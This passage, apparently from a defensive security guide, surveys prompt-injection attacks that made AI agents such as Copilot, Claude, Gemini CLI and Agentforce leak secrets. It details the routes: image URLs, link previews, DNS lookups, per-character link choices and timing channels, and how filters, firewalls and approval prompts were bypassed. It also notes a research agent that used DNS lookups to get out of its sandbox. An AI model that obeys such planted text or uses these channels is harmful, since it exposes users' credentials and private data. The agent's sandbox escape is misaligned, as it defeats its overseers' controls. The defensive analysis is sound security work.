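Invariant Labs say the attacker could get the user's entire chat history if it was in the model's context. The planted instructions covered only the result of an earlier request to list chats, so the attacker would get the contents of that list, which may not include every old message. Invariant Labs give no success rate.

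Two days after publishing, they added a version of the attack that needs no malicious server. The attacker sends the victim a WhatsApp message, which the agent reads when it lists the chats. Their original wording didn't work in a message, so they made the text look like the end of one record in the list, much as an SQL injection breaks out of a form field. The agent then leaked the victim's contacts. They suspect this version was harder because training had taught the model to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

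Both versions needed a credential that lets the caller choose the recipient. With a webhook for one fixed channel, the same trick would have posted the chat list where the user's colleagues could see it. That would be embarrassing, but the attacker would get nothing unless they could also see the channel.

### Private data in a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) applies the attack to a code host. A user has several private repositories and a public one, where anybody can file an issue (GitHub's word for a ticket). The user connects Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and asks it to look at the open issues in the public repository. In one issue, someone complains that the project's author deserves more recognition and requests a section about the author, based on all the author's other repositories.

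The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users permanently allow a tool and then stop watching.

The MCP server worked as designed. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server acts through the user's account. One connection therefore gave the agent private data, text from strangers and a public place to write, a combination that Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies as the lethal trifecta. The data never went to a suspicious server, so a network filter that permits GitHub would not have blocked the leak.

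Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and proposes a rule that allows one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but the one-repository rule would have stopped this leak, because the agent had to read one repository and write to another. The rule would also stop the triage agent from doing its job, which is to compare public tickets with private code. A more practical restriction for that agent is a read-only token for both repositories.

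Later that year GitHub (2025) began scanning its MCP server's calls on public repositories for secrets. This helps prevent leaks of keys and tokens, which often have a recognisable format. The scanner would probably have allowed the pull request in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to emigrate has no such format.

### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents that, unlike the one in the GitHub demonstration, mostly start without a user's question. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found the first case and then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the others. All three agents run on GitHub Actions, which can launch a program whenever somebody opens an issue or pull request. The project's maintainers store the secrets the program needs there, including a key for the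 AI model and a GitHub token.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security problems. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, placed no limit on the model's tools, and let the model's commands inherit every environment variable. When Guan put instructions in a title, the agent listed the running processes with their variables. It reported the output as a security finding, so the Anthropic key and the GitHub token appeared in a comment on the pull request and in the run's log, which few people read. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, adds that the attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the comment.

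The researchers used an issue and a series of comments to give Google's Gemini CLI Action a false section of "trusted" content that permitted the agent to share its key. The agent then posted the key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection, and a person had to assign the issue to it. The researchers hid their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the person assigning it would see only a harmless request. Three further defences then failed in different ways.

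- A filter removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell. The parent process and the MCP server still had them, and a shell command could read the variables of those other processes.
- A scanner checked each upload for tokens by their usual opening characters. The agent had encoded the whole output in base64, a standard way of rewriting data as plain letters and digits, so those characters were gone.
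- A firewall allowed connections only to approved hosts. GitHub was one of them, because the agent has to upload its work there.

The agent uploaded a 158-kilobyte file to a pull request, and the researchers decoded it and found four credentials.

In these attacks, the agent misuses its GitHub access to publish secrets, giving the attacker stolen credentials to use elsewhere. GitHub's automatic workflow tokens normally expire when the job ends, but a model provider's API key keeps working until someone replaces it, and the victim is billed for the attacker's usage.

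Guan reports no success rates. Not every project with such an agent is exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows that run when someone opens a pull request from a fork. But some projects override this default, and it doesn't cover workflows that run when someone opens an issue.

The vendors accepted the reports but mostly made small changes. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. It blocked the one command Guan had used to list processes, but Guan notes that the agent can get the same information by reading system files. Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Google paid $1,337 and, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, added protective wording to the system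 prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After Guan sent evidence from Copilot's own code, GitHub paid $500, called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

When Lyons reported the story in April 2026, none of the three companies had published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and none answered her questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that without an advisory or CVE, scanners for known flaws would not flag an old version, so its users might never learn of the risk. Disclosure has since improved somewhat. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers further critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which an attacker could exploit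 with a single GitHub issue. All three vendors released mitigations, and Anthropic's response included a CVE.

Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets its job requires, so that an agent that summarises issues gets no token with write access. This is sounder than blocking individual commands, but the other steps in the workflow need the same limits. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted actions and distinguishes attacks that work through the agent's own tools from those that work through its output, when a later script acts on the agent's text. An attacker can therefore influence a script that holds a credential even if the agent holds none.

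### The triage agent with a webhook and with a bot token

The triage agent posts its nightly summary through a Slack webhook. Suppose it can't make web requests or write to the code host. Instructions planted in a ticket cause it to include the API key in the summary. The key appears in the team's channel, where colleagues can see and replace it. To get the key, the stranger would need either access to the channel, perhaps through a guest account, or a link in the message that sends the key out.

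Now the team wants threaded reports, so it replaces the webhook with a bot token that has broad scopes. As in many open-source projects, users can join a public support channel in the same Slack workspace. The stranger joins the channel and files a ticket that tells the agent to post its diagnostic details there. The agent makes an ordinary request to Slack, and the stranger reads the key in the support channel, without needing an outside server.

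A token with history scopes also gives the agent more data to leak, because the agent can search the team's private discussions for passwords, customers' names or unfixed security flaws. The agent can read the support channel too, so the stranger can reach it by posting there instead of filing a ticket. Slack alone then supplies all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, as GitHub did in the Invariant Labs case.

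The difference is just as large if the credential leaks. A thief could use the webhook to forge summaries until the team replaces the address, but could use the bot token to read whatever the scopes allow, without posting anything that would alert the team. The token would keep working even if the account of the employee who installed the bot were deactivated, according to Salesforce's *Permission Scopes*. Slack can refuse requests from IP addresses that the workspace hasn't approved. This would stop a thief on another machine, but not the hijacked agent, whose requests come from an approved address.

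If the team needs only a nightly message, the webhook is the better choice. But the real triage agent can also request any web page, so a stranger could make it leak data without using the chat channel, and could even have it send out the webhook's own address.

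## Images, links and previews: leaks when a message is displayed

Suppose the small team takes away the triage agent's web access, so that it can only post to the team's private Slack channel through the webhook. A stranger who can't read the channel files a ticket with planted instructions to end the summary with a link to further details. The link points to the stranger's web server, and its address ends with the API key. When the agent posts the summary, Slack requests the address to show a preview, and the stranger's server logs the key.

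The agent contacted only Slack, so its network log contains nothing unusual. The data leaked because the agent wrote it into a web address that another program then requested. Several kinds of program routinely request such addresses, and so do people.

| Who requests the address | When | Where the request usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A person who clicks a link | When the reader decides to click | The reader's browser |
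| A chat window that loads an image | As the answer appears | The reader's browser |
| A chat service that fetches a preview | When the message arrives, even if nobody reads it | The chat service's servers |
| A mail or chat client that loads remote images | When the recipient opens the message | The recipient's device |

Network rules on the agent's machine don't apply to any of these requests.

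### A person clicks a link

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, describes a leak that requires a click. Slack AI answers a user's questions by searching the messages the user is allowed to read, including those in every public channel of the workspace, even channels the user has never joined.

In the demonstration, a user had saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, an ordinary member of the same workspace, created a public channel and posted an instruction to answer questions about the key with an error message and a link for signing in again, with the key in the link's address. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search added both messages to the prompt. The model followed the instruction, and clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker's server.

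The user had little chance of tracing the attack, because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, the answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either demonstration.

Slack initially called the evidence insufficient, because members are supposed to be able to search public channels. That explains how the attacker's message reached the prompt, but not why the answer contained a link that sent private data elsewhere. PromptArmor also expected that attackers would soon not need to be members, because Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files and a user might upload a PDF with hidden instructions. PromptArmor had not tested this.

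### A chat window loads an image

An attacker can use an image to steal data without the user clicking anything. Most chat windows display a model's answer as Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark headings, links and images. To show an image, the browser requests it from the address in the answer. If planted text makes the model add an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains private data, the browser sends the data there as soon as it displays the answer. The server can return a single transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing odd.

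In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer, Amazon Q and NotebookLM as earlier products with this flaw. The usual fix is to block images from untrusted domains.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had that protection and others when researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, an attack that began with one email from outside the organisation. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the email got past four protections.

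1. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions. The researchers worded theirs as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
2. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers. It recognised the common Markdown notation, but not a variant that puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote.
3. The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any page on request, so it relayed the data to the attacker.
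4. Copilot normally named its sources. The email asked the reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link, though they do have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers repeated their instructions throughout one long email, under headings such as employee onboarding and leave of absence. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

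*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the discovery to January 2025 and Microsoft's fix to May. Aim Security published its account on 11 June, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, and according to Ravia, administrators had no setting that would have prevented the leak.

Related flaws have since appeared in the same product. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attack called SearchLeak, in which the victim clicks a link that opens Copilot's search page with an instruction already in the query. Copilot looks up an email and puts its title in an image address. The browser requests the image while the answer is still arriving, so a check on the finished answer would be too late. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Microsoft patched this flaw in June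 2026.

On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks. Simonovich (2026) announced them in *ReLeak*, and Faisal (2026) explains the mechanisms in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. One again used an image, and another ran code that escaped its sandbox. In the third, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's own background processing later accessed the file, and the data left the organisation. An agent can therefore leak data through a file it has saved, even if nobody opens it. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

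### One image per character

GitHub had a stricter defence than a list of approved sites. When a page on GitHub includes an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a cryptographically signed address on its own proxy server, Camo. Camo fetches the image only if the signature is valid. A model can't compute a signature, so it can't make Camo request a new address containing a stolen credential.

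Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the company's researchers got around this in June 2025. The researcher set up an image address for each letter and symbol and used GitHub's public interface to get a valid signature for each address. The researcher then hid a comment in a pull request that gave GitHub's Copilot Chat the signed addresses and told it to spell out private text with the images as a game.

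When another user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, it used its permission to read that user's private repositories and answered with a row of invisible images. The user's browser requested the images in order through Camo, and the researcher's server logged one character per image. The researcher also had Copilot add a random number to each image's address, so that a repeated character would cause a new request instead of loading from a cache.

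In this way, the researcher obtained the description of an unfixed security flaw from a private project. In another test, Copilot searched the victim's code for a cloud access key and leaked the result. Leaking a 40-character key takes 40 images, which is practical, but leaking a whole repository would take far too many. Legit Security reports no success rate, and a model that skipped or swapped images would garble the key.

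The signatures prevented Copilot from writing new addresses, as designed, but it could still choose among addresses that the researcher had prepared, and the sequence of choices spelled out the secret. GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025 by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* adds that GitHub also blocked this use of Camo.

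### A chat service fetches a preview

Slack, Discord and similar services fetch the pages linked in a message so they can show a title and picture under it. Developers call this unfurling. It sends the same kind of request as a click would, even if nobody has read the message.

Johann Rehberger's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Embrace The Red, August 2024) demonstrates this with an incoming webhook. Rehberger posted a link to his own site, and the site's log recorded a visit from Slack's link-expanding program. Slack previews links in webhook posts by default, according to its documentation, so limiting the triage agent to one channel doesn't prevent the leak. Attackers can also use invisible characters to hide the data in the link from people reading the message.

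Slack lets the sender turn off previews with two settings in each message, one for links and one for media. But if the agent holds the webhook and writes its own requests, planted text can get it to omit those settings. The settings are reliable only when software that the agent can't change composes the message.

In February 2026, PromptArmor tried to find out which combinations of app and agent were exposed, using a public test page described in its *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. Users had their own agents post a link to the page, which logged any preview request along with the data in the address. Users could then report which app and agent they had used, even if there was no preview. The table combines the results summarised in Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack* with PromptArmor's own finding on Telegram. OpenClaw is an agent that people operate through chat apps.

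| App | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | Exposed, with the most reports |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Exposed |
| Slack | Cursor's Slackbot | Exposed |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | Exposed by default |
| Slack | Claude | Less vulnerable |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | Less vulnerable |

These reports come from volunteers rather than a controlled trial, so the number for each combination of app and agent depends on how many people tried it. A log entry shows that something fetched a preview, but not how often planted text would get the agent to write the link. Still, Slack and OpenClaw each appear in both exposed and less vulnerable combinations, so neither the app nor the agent alone determines the result.

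PromptArmor would like chat apps to offer preview settings for individual channels. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that the company places much of the responsibility on the platforms. But agent developers can already do a good deal. They can use Slack's two message settings, and one line in OpenClaw's configuration file turns off previews on Telegram. When PromptArmor's readers repeated the Telegram test with that line in place, the page was expected to receive nothing.

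### Copilot Cowork writes to its own user

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works in the cloud with its user's permissions. It can read the user's mail and files, write documents, and send messages through Outlook and Teams. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) found that Cowork sent messages without asking when the only recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

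The exception for messages to oneself could leak data, even though the user can already read everything Cowork can. The messages could contain images from outside sites, which Teams or Outlook requested when the user opened the message. Cowork could also obtain pre-authenticated download links for the user's files, which let anyone who has them download the files without signing in. An attacker therefore only had to fit a link into the image's web address, not a whole document.

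The attack started with a skill, a file of instructions that Cowork follows for a recurring task. People often download skills that others share online. Five of the 81 lines in PromptArmor's skill were malicious.

1. The user uploads the skill and later asks Cowork to review the week's work.
2. Cowork loads the skill. The planted lines describe a service that makes document previews for the summary.
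3. Cowork finds the user's recent files and gets a pre-authenticated link for each one.
4. It writes a Teams message to the user with images on the attacker's site. Each image address contains one of the links.
5. Cowork sends the message without asking for approval.
6. The user opens Teams, which requests the images. The attacker's server logs the links, and the attacker downloads the files.

The user had little chance to catch this in time, because Cowork's record of the task listed the Teams action but not the message's content, even when the user expanded the entry. The user had to open the message in Teams to read it, and opening it triggered the leak.

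The full chain worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Cowork first ran in its automatic mode, which chooses between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same planted text also worked with Opus 4.7 selected directly. That model searched more thoroughly and leaked more files, including every document from the user's other Cowork sessions that week.

Five trials are too few for a precise rate. An attack that worked only 55 percent of the time would still succeed in all five trials about one time in twenty. The planted text also had an advantage, because a skill is supposed to contain instructions. PromptArmor says the attack doesn't depend on where the text comes from and could start from a web page or a connected tool. That is plausible, but the trials don't show that it would work as often. A weekly review is the kind of job people schedule, and Cowork would then repeat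 the theft each week unsupervised, as long as the user kept opening the messages.

PromptArmor published the attack as a risk of the product's design rather than a bug, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a fix. Microsoft did fix a different flaw, described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. In that attack, a skill brought a malicious script into Cowork's sandbox, which had no network access. The script passed addresses to a file-syncing service outside the sandbox, which requested them. This let the attacker send commands and receive data, even after the user had clicked the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it. That fix wouldn't stop the attack on messages, because that attack doesn't use the syncing service.

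Microsoft's approval rule considered only who would receive the message. But when a client loads remote images, it also sends a request to every server that hosts one. A message sent only to its owner can therefore still cause egress, and in this case it was used to exfiltrate data.

Saving results to the user's own storage doesn't fully prevent leaks either. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration in which an attacker had already broken into a user's OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. The attacker altered a Cowork skill that summarised newsletters from the user's private Gmail account. Cowork then saved personal details from the mailbox, including a password and a card number, in a OneDrive folder that the attacker could read. This attacker had more access than a stranger who submits a ticket, but in both cases the agent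 wrongly treated the user's own space as private.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedies either keep addresses that contain private data out of messages or stop programs from requesting those addresses. Each covers only some of the routes by which data can leak.

| Remedy | What it stops | What can still leak data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Images, and links hidden behind a label | Previews of bare addresses, and clicks | No charts, screenshots or formatted tables |
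| Previews off | The chat service's automatic request | Images and clicks | Readers lose the title and picture of linked pages |
| Image loading blocked | Requests from chat windows and mail clients | Previews and clicks | Useful images disappear too |
| All links removed | Previews and clicks | Images, and any notation the filter misses | Readers have to look up tickets and files themselves |
| Links rewritten through a signing proxy | New addresses that the agent makes up | Choices among addresses signed in advance | Somebody has to run the proxy, and unsigned links stop working |

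Sending messages as plain text does not by itself prevent leaks in Slack. Rehberger's test message was plain text, but Slack recognised the address in it and fetched the page. A team that posts through a webhook therefore also has to turn off previews. Blocking images only from unknown sites or senders is less disruptive than blocking all images, but it can miss attacks. EchoLeak went through an approved site, and in the Cowork case the sender was the user's own account, which a mail program is likely to trust.

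A filter that removes links has to parse text exactly as the display program does. Microsoft's filter failed against EchoLeak because the chat window supported a notation that the filter didn't. It is safer to convert the answer to its final form first, then remove every link and image whose address isn't on a short list of approved ones. The software can also create the links itself. For example, the triage agent could supply only ticket numbers, and the harness would turn them into links to the team's tracker and delete any other address, but the summary then couldn't link to a helpful outside page.

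For Cowork, PromptArmor suggests blocking file downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, where many companies keep shared documents. Cowork could still read those files but couldn't get download links for them. The block would also make the files much less convenient for people, who could open them only in a browser and couldn't print them, sync them, or edit them in the Word or Excel apps. Even with downloads blocked, a hijacked agent could still leak a few lines of a document by copying them into an image address.

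PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) also recommends that an administrator review each skill and that companies forbid users from turning off the approval prompt for sending messages. Reviewing skills could catch the five planted lines. The approval prompt would not have helped, because Cowork didn't show one for messages to the user. Microsoft could add one, but users who must approve every reminder to themselves may soon stop reading the prompts.

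For the triage agent, the least disruptive combination is probably a plain-text summary with previews off, sent by software that the agent can't alter. A colleague could still click a bad link, but the message would show the whole address, with the key readable unless the agent had disguised it.

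## Name lookups and link choices: leaks without a free-form message

Suppose the small team sends the summary as plain text with previews off, and puts a firewall around the triage agent's workspace that blocks connections to every server the team hasn't approved. The agent can still run shell commands. Following planted text, it tries to contact a server whose name begins with the API key and ends with the stranger's domain. The firewall blocks the connection, but the workspace first has to look up the server's numerical address, and that lookup sends the full name, including the key, to the stranger.

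### Data in a name lookup

Programs find servers through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. A program sends a name to a resolver, a server that looks up names. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks the domain's name server, which the domain's owner controls. The owner can log each new name looked up under the domain. The part of the name before the domain can be almost any short text, so an agent can leak a key by looking up a name that contains it. DNS treats capital and small letters alike, so the agent may first have to rewrite the key using a smaller set of characters, but a 20-character key still fits easily in one name.

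The agent's own resolver passes the name to the stranger's server, so the agent never contacts that server directly. Firewalls often leave this path open because little software works without it.

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a small open-weight model to steal a secret from its environment whenever it had a shell. They ran it in a container behind a gateway that dropped all traffic except name lookups, and still recovered the whole secret from the lookup log. When they switched to a resolver that answered only for approved names, the leak stopped and the refused lookups revealed the attack. Their model was malicious from the start, so its success rate doesn't apply to agents hijacked by planted text, but a hijacked agent could use the same route.

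Haryati and Zychlinski also describe earlier cases in commercial systems. The security firm Check Point found a DNS leak in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which OpenAI had documented as unable to make outbound requests. Researchers at Unit 42 got data out of a similar Amazon environment and could send commands back in. Amazon then steered customers towards a setup with a DNS firewall. At OpenAI, no attacker was involved when a research agent found that its sandbox could still look up domain names and used this to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused tool-use training for its most capable models until it had dealt with the problem.

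### SalesBleed

Opening a link or loading an image also starts with a name lookup, so software that screens addresses has to finish before any other program acts on them. Salesforce had such software in Agentforce, its platform for agents that work with customer records.

Many companies that use Salesforce have a public web form, called Web-to-Lead, that saves what a visitor types as a sales lead. In September 2025 Willison described an attack called ForcedLeak, in which the security firm Noma planted instructions in this form. When an employee asked the agent about the lead, the agent put customers' email addresses into the URL of an image. Salesforce loaded images only from approved domains, but one domain's registration had expired and the researchers had bought it. Salesforce corrected its list of approved domains and added a control called Trusted URLs. According to PromptArmor, this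 control replaces unapproved URLs in the agent's answer with a placeholder before the browser displays it.

Zenity Labs announced on 24 September 2026 that it had bypassed this control using the same public form, in an attack it called SalesBleed. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, the control mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so the agent could return an image whose address contained company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Agentforce could show the employee a message that it had blocked the content when the data had already left. The planted record stayed in the database, so each new question about it could trigger the attack again.

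Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, calls the leak DNS-based, whereas Antipov describes an image request to the attacker's server. Both can be right, because the browser must look up the server's name before requesting the image. If the name contains the data, the lookup leaks it even when the image request fails.

In a second version, Slack fetched the address to generate a link preview. Zenity also found that the agent could post phishing messages in Slack threads without asking the employee or identifying who had triggered them.

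Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Salesforce fixed the address check on 18 August, by Poireault's account, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. By 21 September, Zenity had also confirmed that Agentforce asks the user before risky Slack actions by default. In *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, 三村 (2026) reports no CVE and no public evidence that attackers used the flaws, and notes that Trusted URLs doesn't prevent prompt injection. The agent still reads text from strangers alongside private records, so the safety of those records depends on the address check.

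### How much a choice reveals

A stricter harness lets the agent open only links that somebody else has written. The agent then can't put a key into an address, but it still chooses which link to open. If the attacker wrote the links and can see the requests, each choice passes on some information. In CamoLeak, Copilot leaked private text this way, spelling it out with a set of prepared images.

Information is measurable in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An agent that opens one of N links reveals at most

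log₂ N bits,

and k such requests reveal at most k × log₂ N. The agent reaches the maximum only if it is equally likely to open any of the links and makes no mistakes.

A random 20-character key drawn from the 62 letters and digits contains 20 × log₂ 62, or about 119 bits. A choice among 26 links carries about 4.7 bits. Since 119 / 4.7 is a little over 25, 26 requests are enough to leak the key.

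| Links to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for the whole key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 120 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 26 |
| 62 | 5.95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 12 |

Capping the number of links on a page would help little, because increasing the links from 26 to 1,000 only cuts the requests needed to leak the key by about half. For an attacker, 62 links may be the most practical number, since each link can stand for one character of the key. With 26 links, the agent could leak the key in 26 requests, but it would have to convert the whole key into a single large number and rewrite it in a 26-letter alphabet. A model could easily get that wrong without running code. Using two links for each character would avoid the conversion but take 40 requests.

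### The web-fetch rule and its gap

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a web-fetch tool that applies this restriction. In the chat app, Claude remembers facts from earlier conversations, so an attacker might plant text on a web page to get Claude to add those facts to an address and open it. According to Willison (2026), the tool was meant to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. The harness enforces this rule, so it blocks any address the model makes up, however persuasive the planted text is.

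But the tool also accepted links inside pages it had already fetched. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a developer guide that predates the attack, lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses and warns that some risk remains.

In July 2026 Ayush Paul demonstrated an attack that used this gap. Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop that showed its planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have seen nothing odd. The text gave Claude a routine-sounding reason to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Each page had links for the next letter, and the server's log recorded which ones Claude followed. Paul obtained the user's name, employer and home city this way.

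In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb calculates how much information these link choices could carry. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each request could carry up to 4.75 bits. About 30 requests could therefore carry up to 143 bits, more than the 20-character key contains. The name, employer and city probably contain much less than 143 bits, because some names and cities are far more common than others. dyb adds that Paul had never told Claude the city, which Claude inferred from the name of a school hackathon. Deleting a sensitive fact from Claude's memory may therefore not be enough if other facts imply it.

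Anthropic paid no bounty because it had already found the problem internally. It stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages. This prevents the attacker from supplying new links, but it also removes an ordinary way for Claude to browse a site with several pages.

Developers who build their own agents on Claude have to make this change themselves. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the developer guide as of November 2026, describes a tool that still permits links from fetched pages by default, though a setting can turn them off. The tool refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or key unless the developer or user supplied it. That check can catch a whole key in one address, but it is unlikely to catch a key leaked through a series of addresses that each stand for a single character.

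The same guide describes another gap. By default, the tool accepts any address that appears in the output of the developer's own tools, even if Claude wrote it. If one of those tools runs code, Claude can write a program that prints a new address and then open that address, which the rule was meant to prevent. Developers can exclude the code tool's output, and probably should if the agent handles private data.

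Even the stricter rule in the chat app leaves the agent some choice of links, because a user may paste in text that contains many of them. OpenAI's check for ChatGPT, which looks for an address in an index of public pages, has a similar limit. An attacker could in principle publish a page for each letter, wait for the crawler to index the pages, and have the agent spell out private data by the order in which it opens them, even though no address would contain that data.

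### Timing and other covert channels

An agent that is allowed to open only one page can still leak data if the attacker can see when requests for that page arrive. The agent waits 10 seconds between requests to send a 0 and 20 seconds to send a 1. Sending the 20-character key takes 120 waits, or about half an hour if zeros and ones are equally common. Every request is identical, so a filter that checks only their contents can't detect the leak.

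This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and so is a choice among links. Lampson gave the example of a program that varied its load on a shared machine. dyb lists other signals an observer might see, including the order of requests, the number of calls and which tool the agent uses.

Timing channels are less reliable than link choices because the model's response time varies and the network adds delays, so a short pause may look like a long one. The agent can compensate by using longer pauses or repeating each bit, but that slows the leak. A model with a shell can wait for an exact number of seconds, while one that can only call a fetch tool has poor control over its timing. The attacker must also be able to see the requests, which an outsider can't do if the agent contacts only a private service.

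### Lowering the rate

A resolver that refuses names outside a fixed list can stop leaks through name lookups, provided the agent can't use another resolver. Making the agent use the company's resolver doesn't help if that resolver forwards every query to the internet. How much a fixed list limits the agent depends on its job. An agent that builds software from a few known sites can work with a short list, but the triage agent has to open whatever pages the tickets link to.

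Limiting the number of requests caps how much an agent can leak. With five requests and 26 links per page, an agent can reveal at most 23.5 bits. That leaves more than 95 bits of the 20-character key unknown, far too many to guess. But a six-digit login code contains just under 20 bits, so the same five requests could reveal all of it. The limit also has to apply across sessions, because an agent that runs every night with five requests could send the whole key in six nights if the attacker can tell which part arrives each night. Anthropic's tool has an optional limit, but it applies to a single turn of the conversation and is off by default.

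Refusing to follow untrusted links is more effective, because the attacker then can't supply new choices after each request. As a compromise, dyb suggests following links only on sites that the user has approved in that conversation. dyb also proposes an alarm for when each address is one character longer than the one before, as in Paul's attack, but concedes that ordinary numbered pages can trigger it too. An attacker could avoid the alarm by giving the links random names of equal length.

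The harness can reduce timing leaks by sending requests at fixed intervals or adding random delays. Fixed intervals remove most of the signal in the gaps between requests, but the agent can still leak data by choosing whether to send a request at all. Random delays make the attacker collect more observations.

These measures seldom reduce the rate to zero, because a useful agent decides what to do next based on what it has read. If private data can affect any request that an outsider sees, the request can reveal something about the data. Ruling out such leaks would require the requests to be the same whatever the private data was.

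The triage agent could come close to this if the order of its work changed. A separate program with no access to the key or the private repository would first fetch every page linked from the night's tickets. The agent would then read the saved pages with its web access and name lookups turned off. The stranger's server would receive the same requests whatever the key was. If something in the private code made another web page worth reading, the agent couldn't fetch it, and a person would have to look it up in the morning.

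## How far model training, content filters and human approval help

The small team could also leave the triage agent's access as it is and try to make a leak less likely. It could choose a model trained to ignore planted instructions, add filters that look for hostile text coming in or secrets going out, or have a person approve each action. Each defence depends on a person or program judging a text or action correctly, and a stranger who can keep filing tickets needs only one wrong judgement to succeed.

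### Attack rates of recent models

AI companies attack their own models during training to teach them to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model that followed in September, gives a rate of 0.21 percent. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

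Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents, and turns the best attacks into benchmarks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that on one of these benchmarks, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. An attacker who had 100 attempts and could adapt them along the way succeeded 5 to 6 percent of the time.

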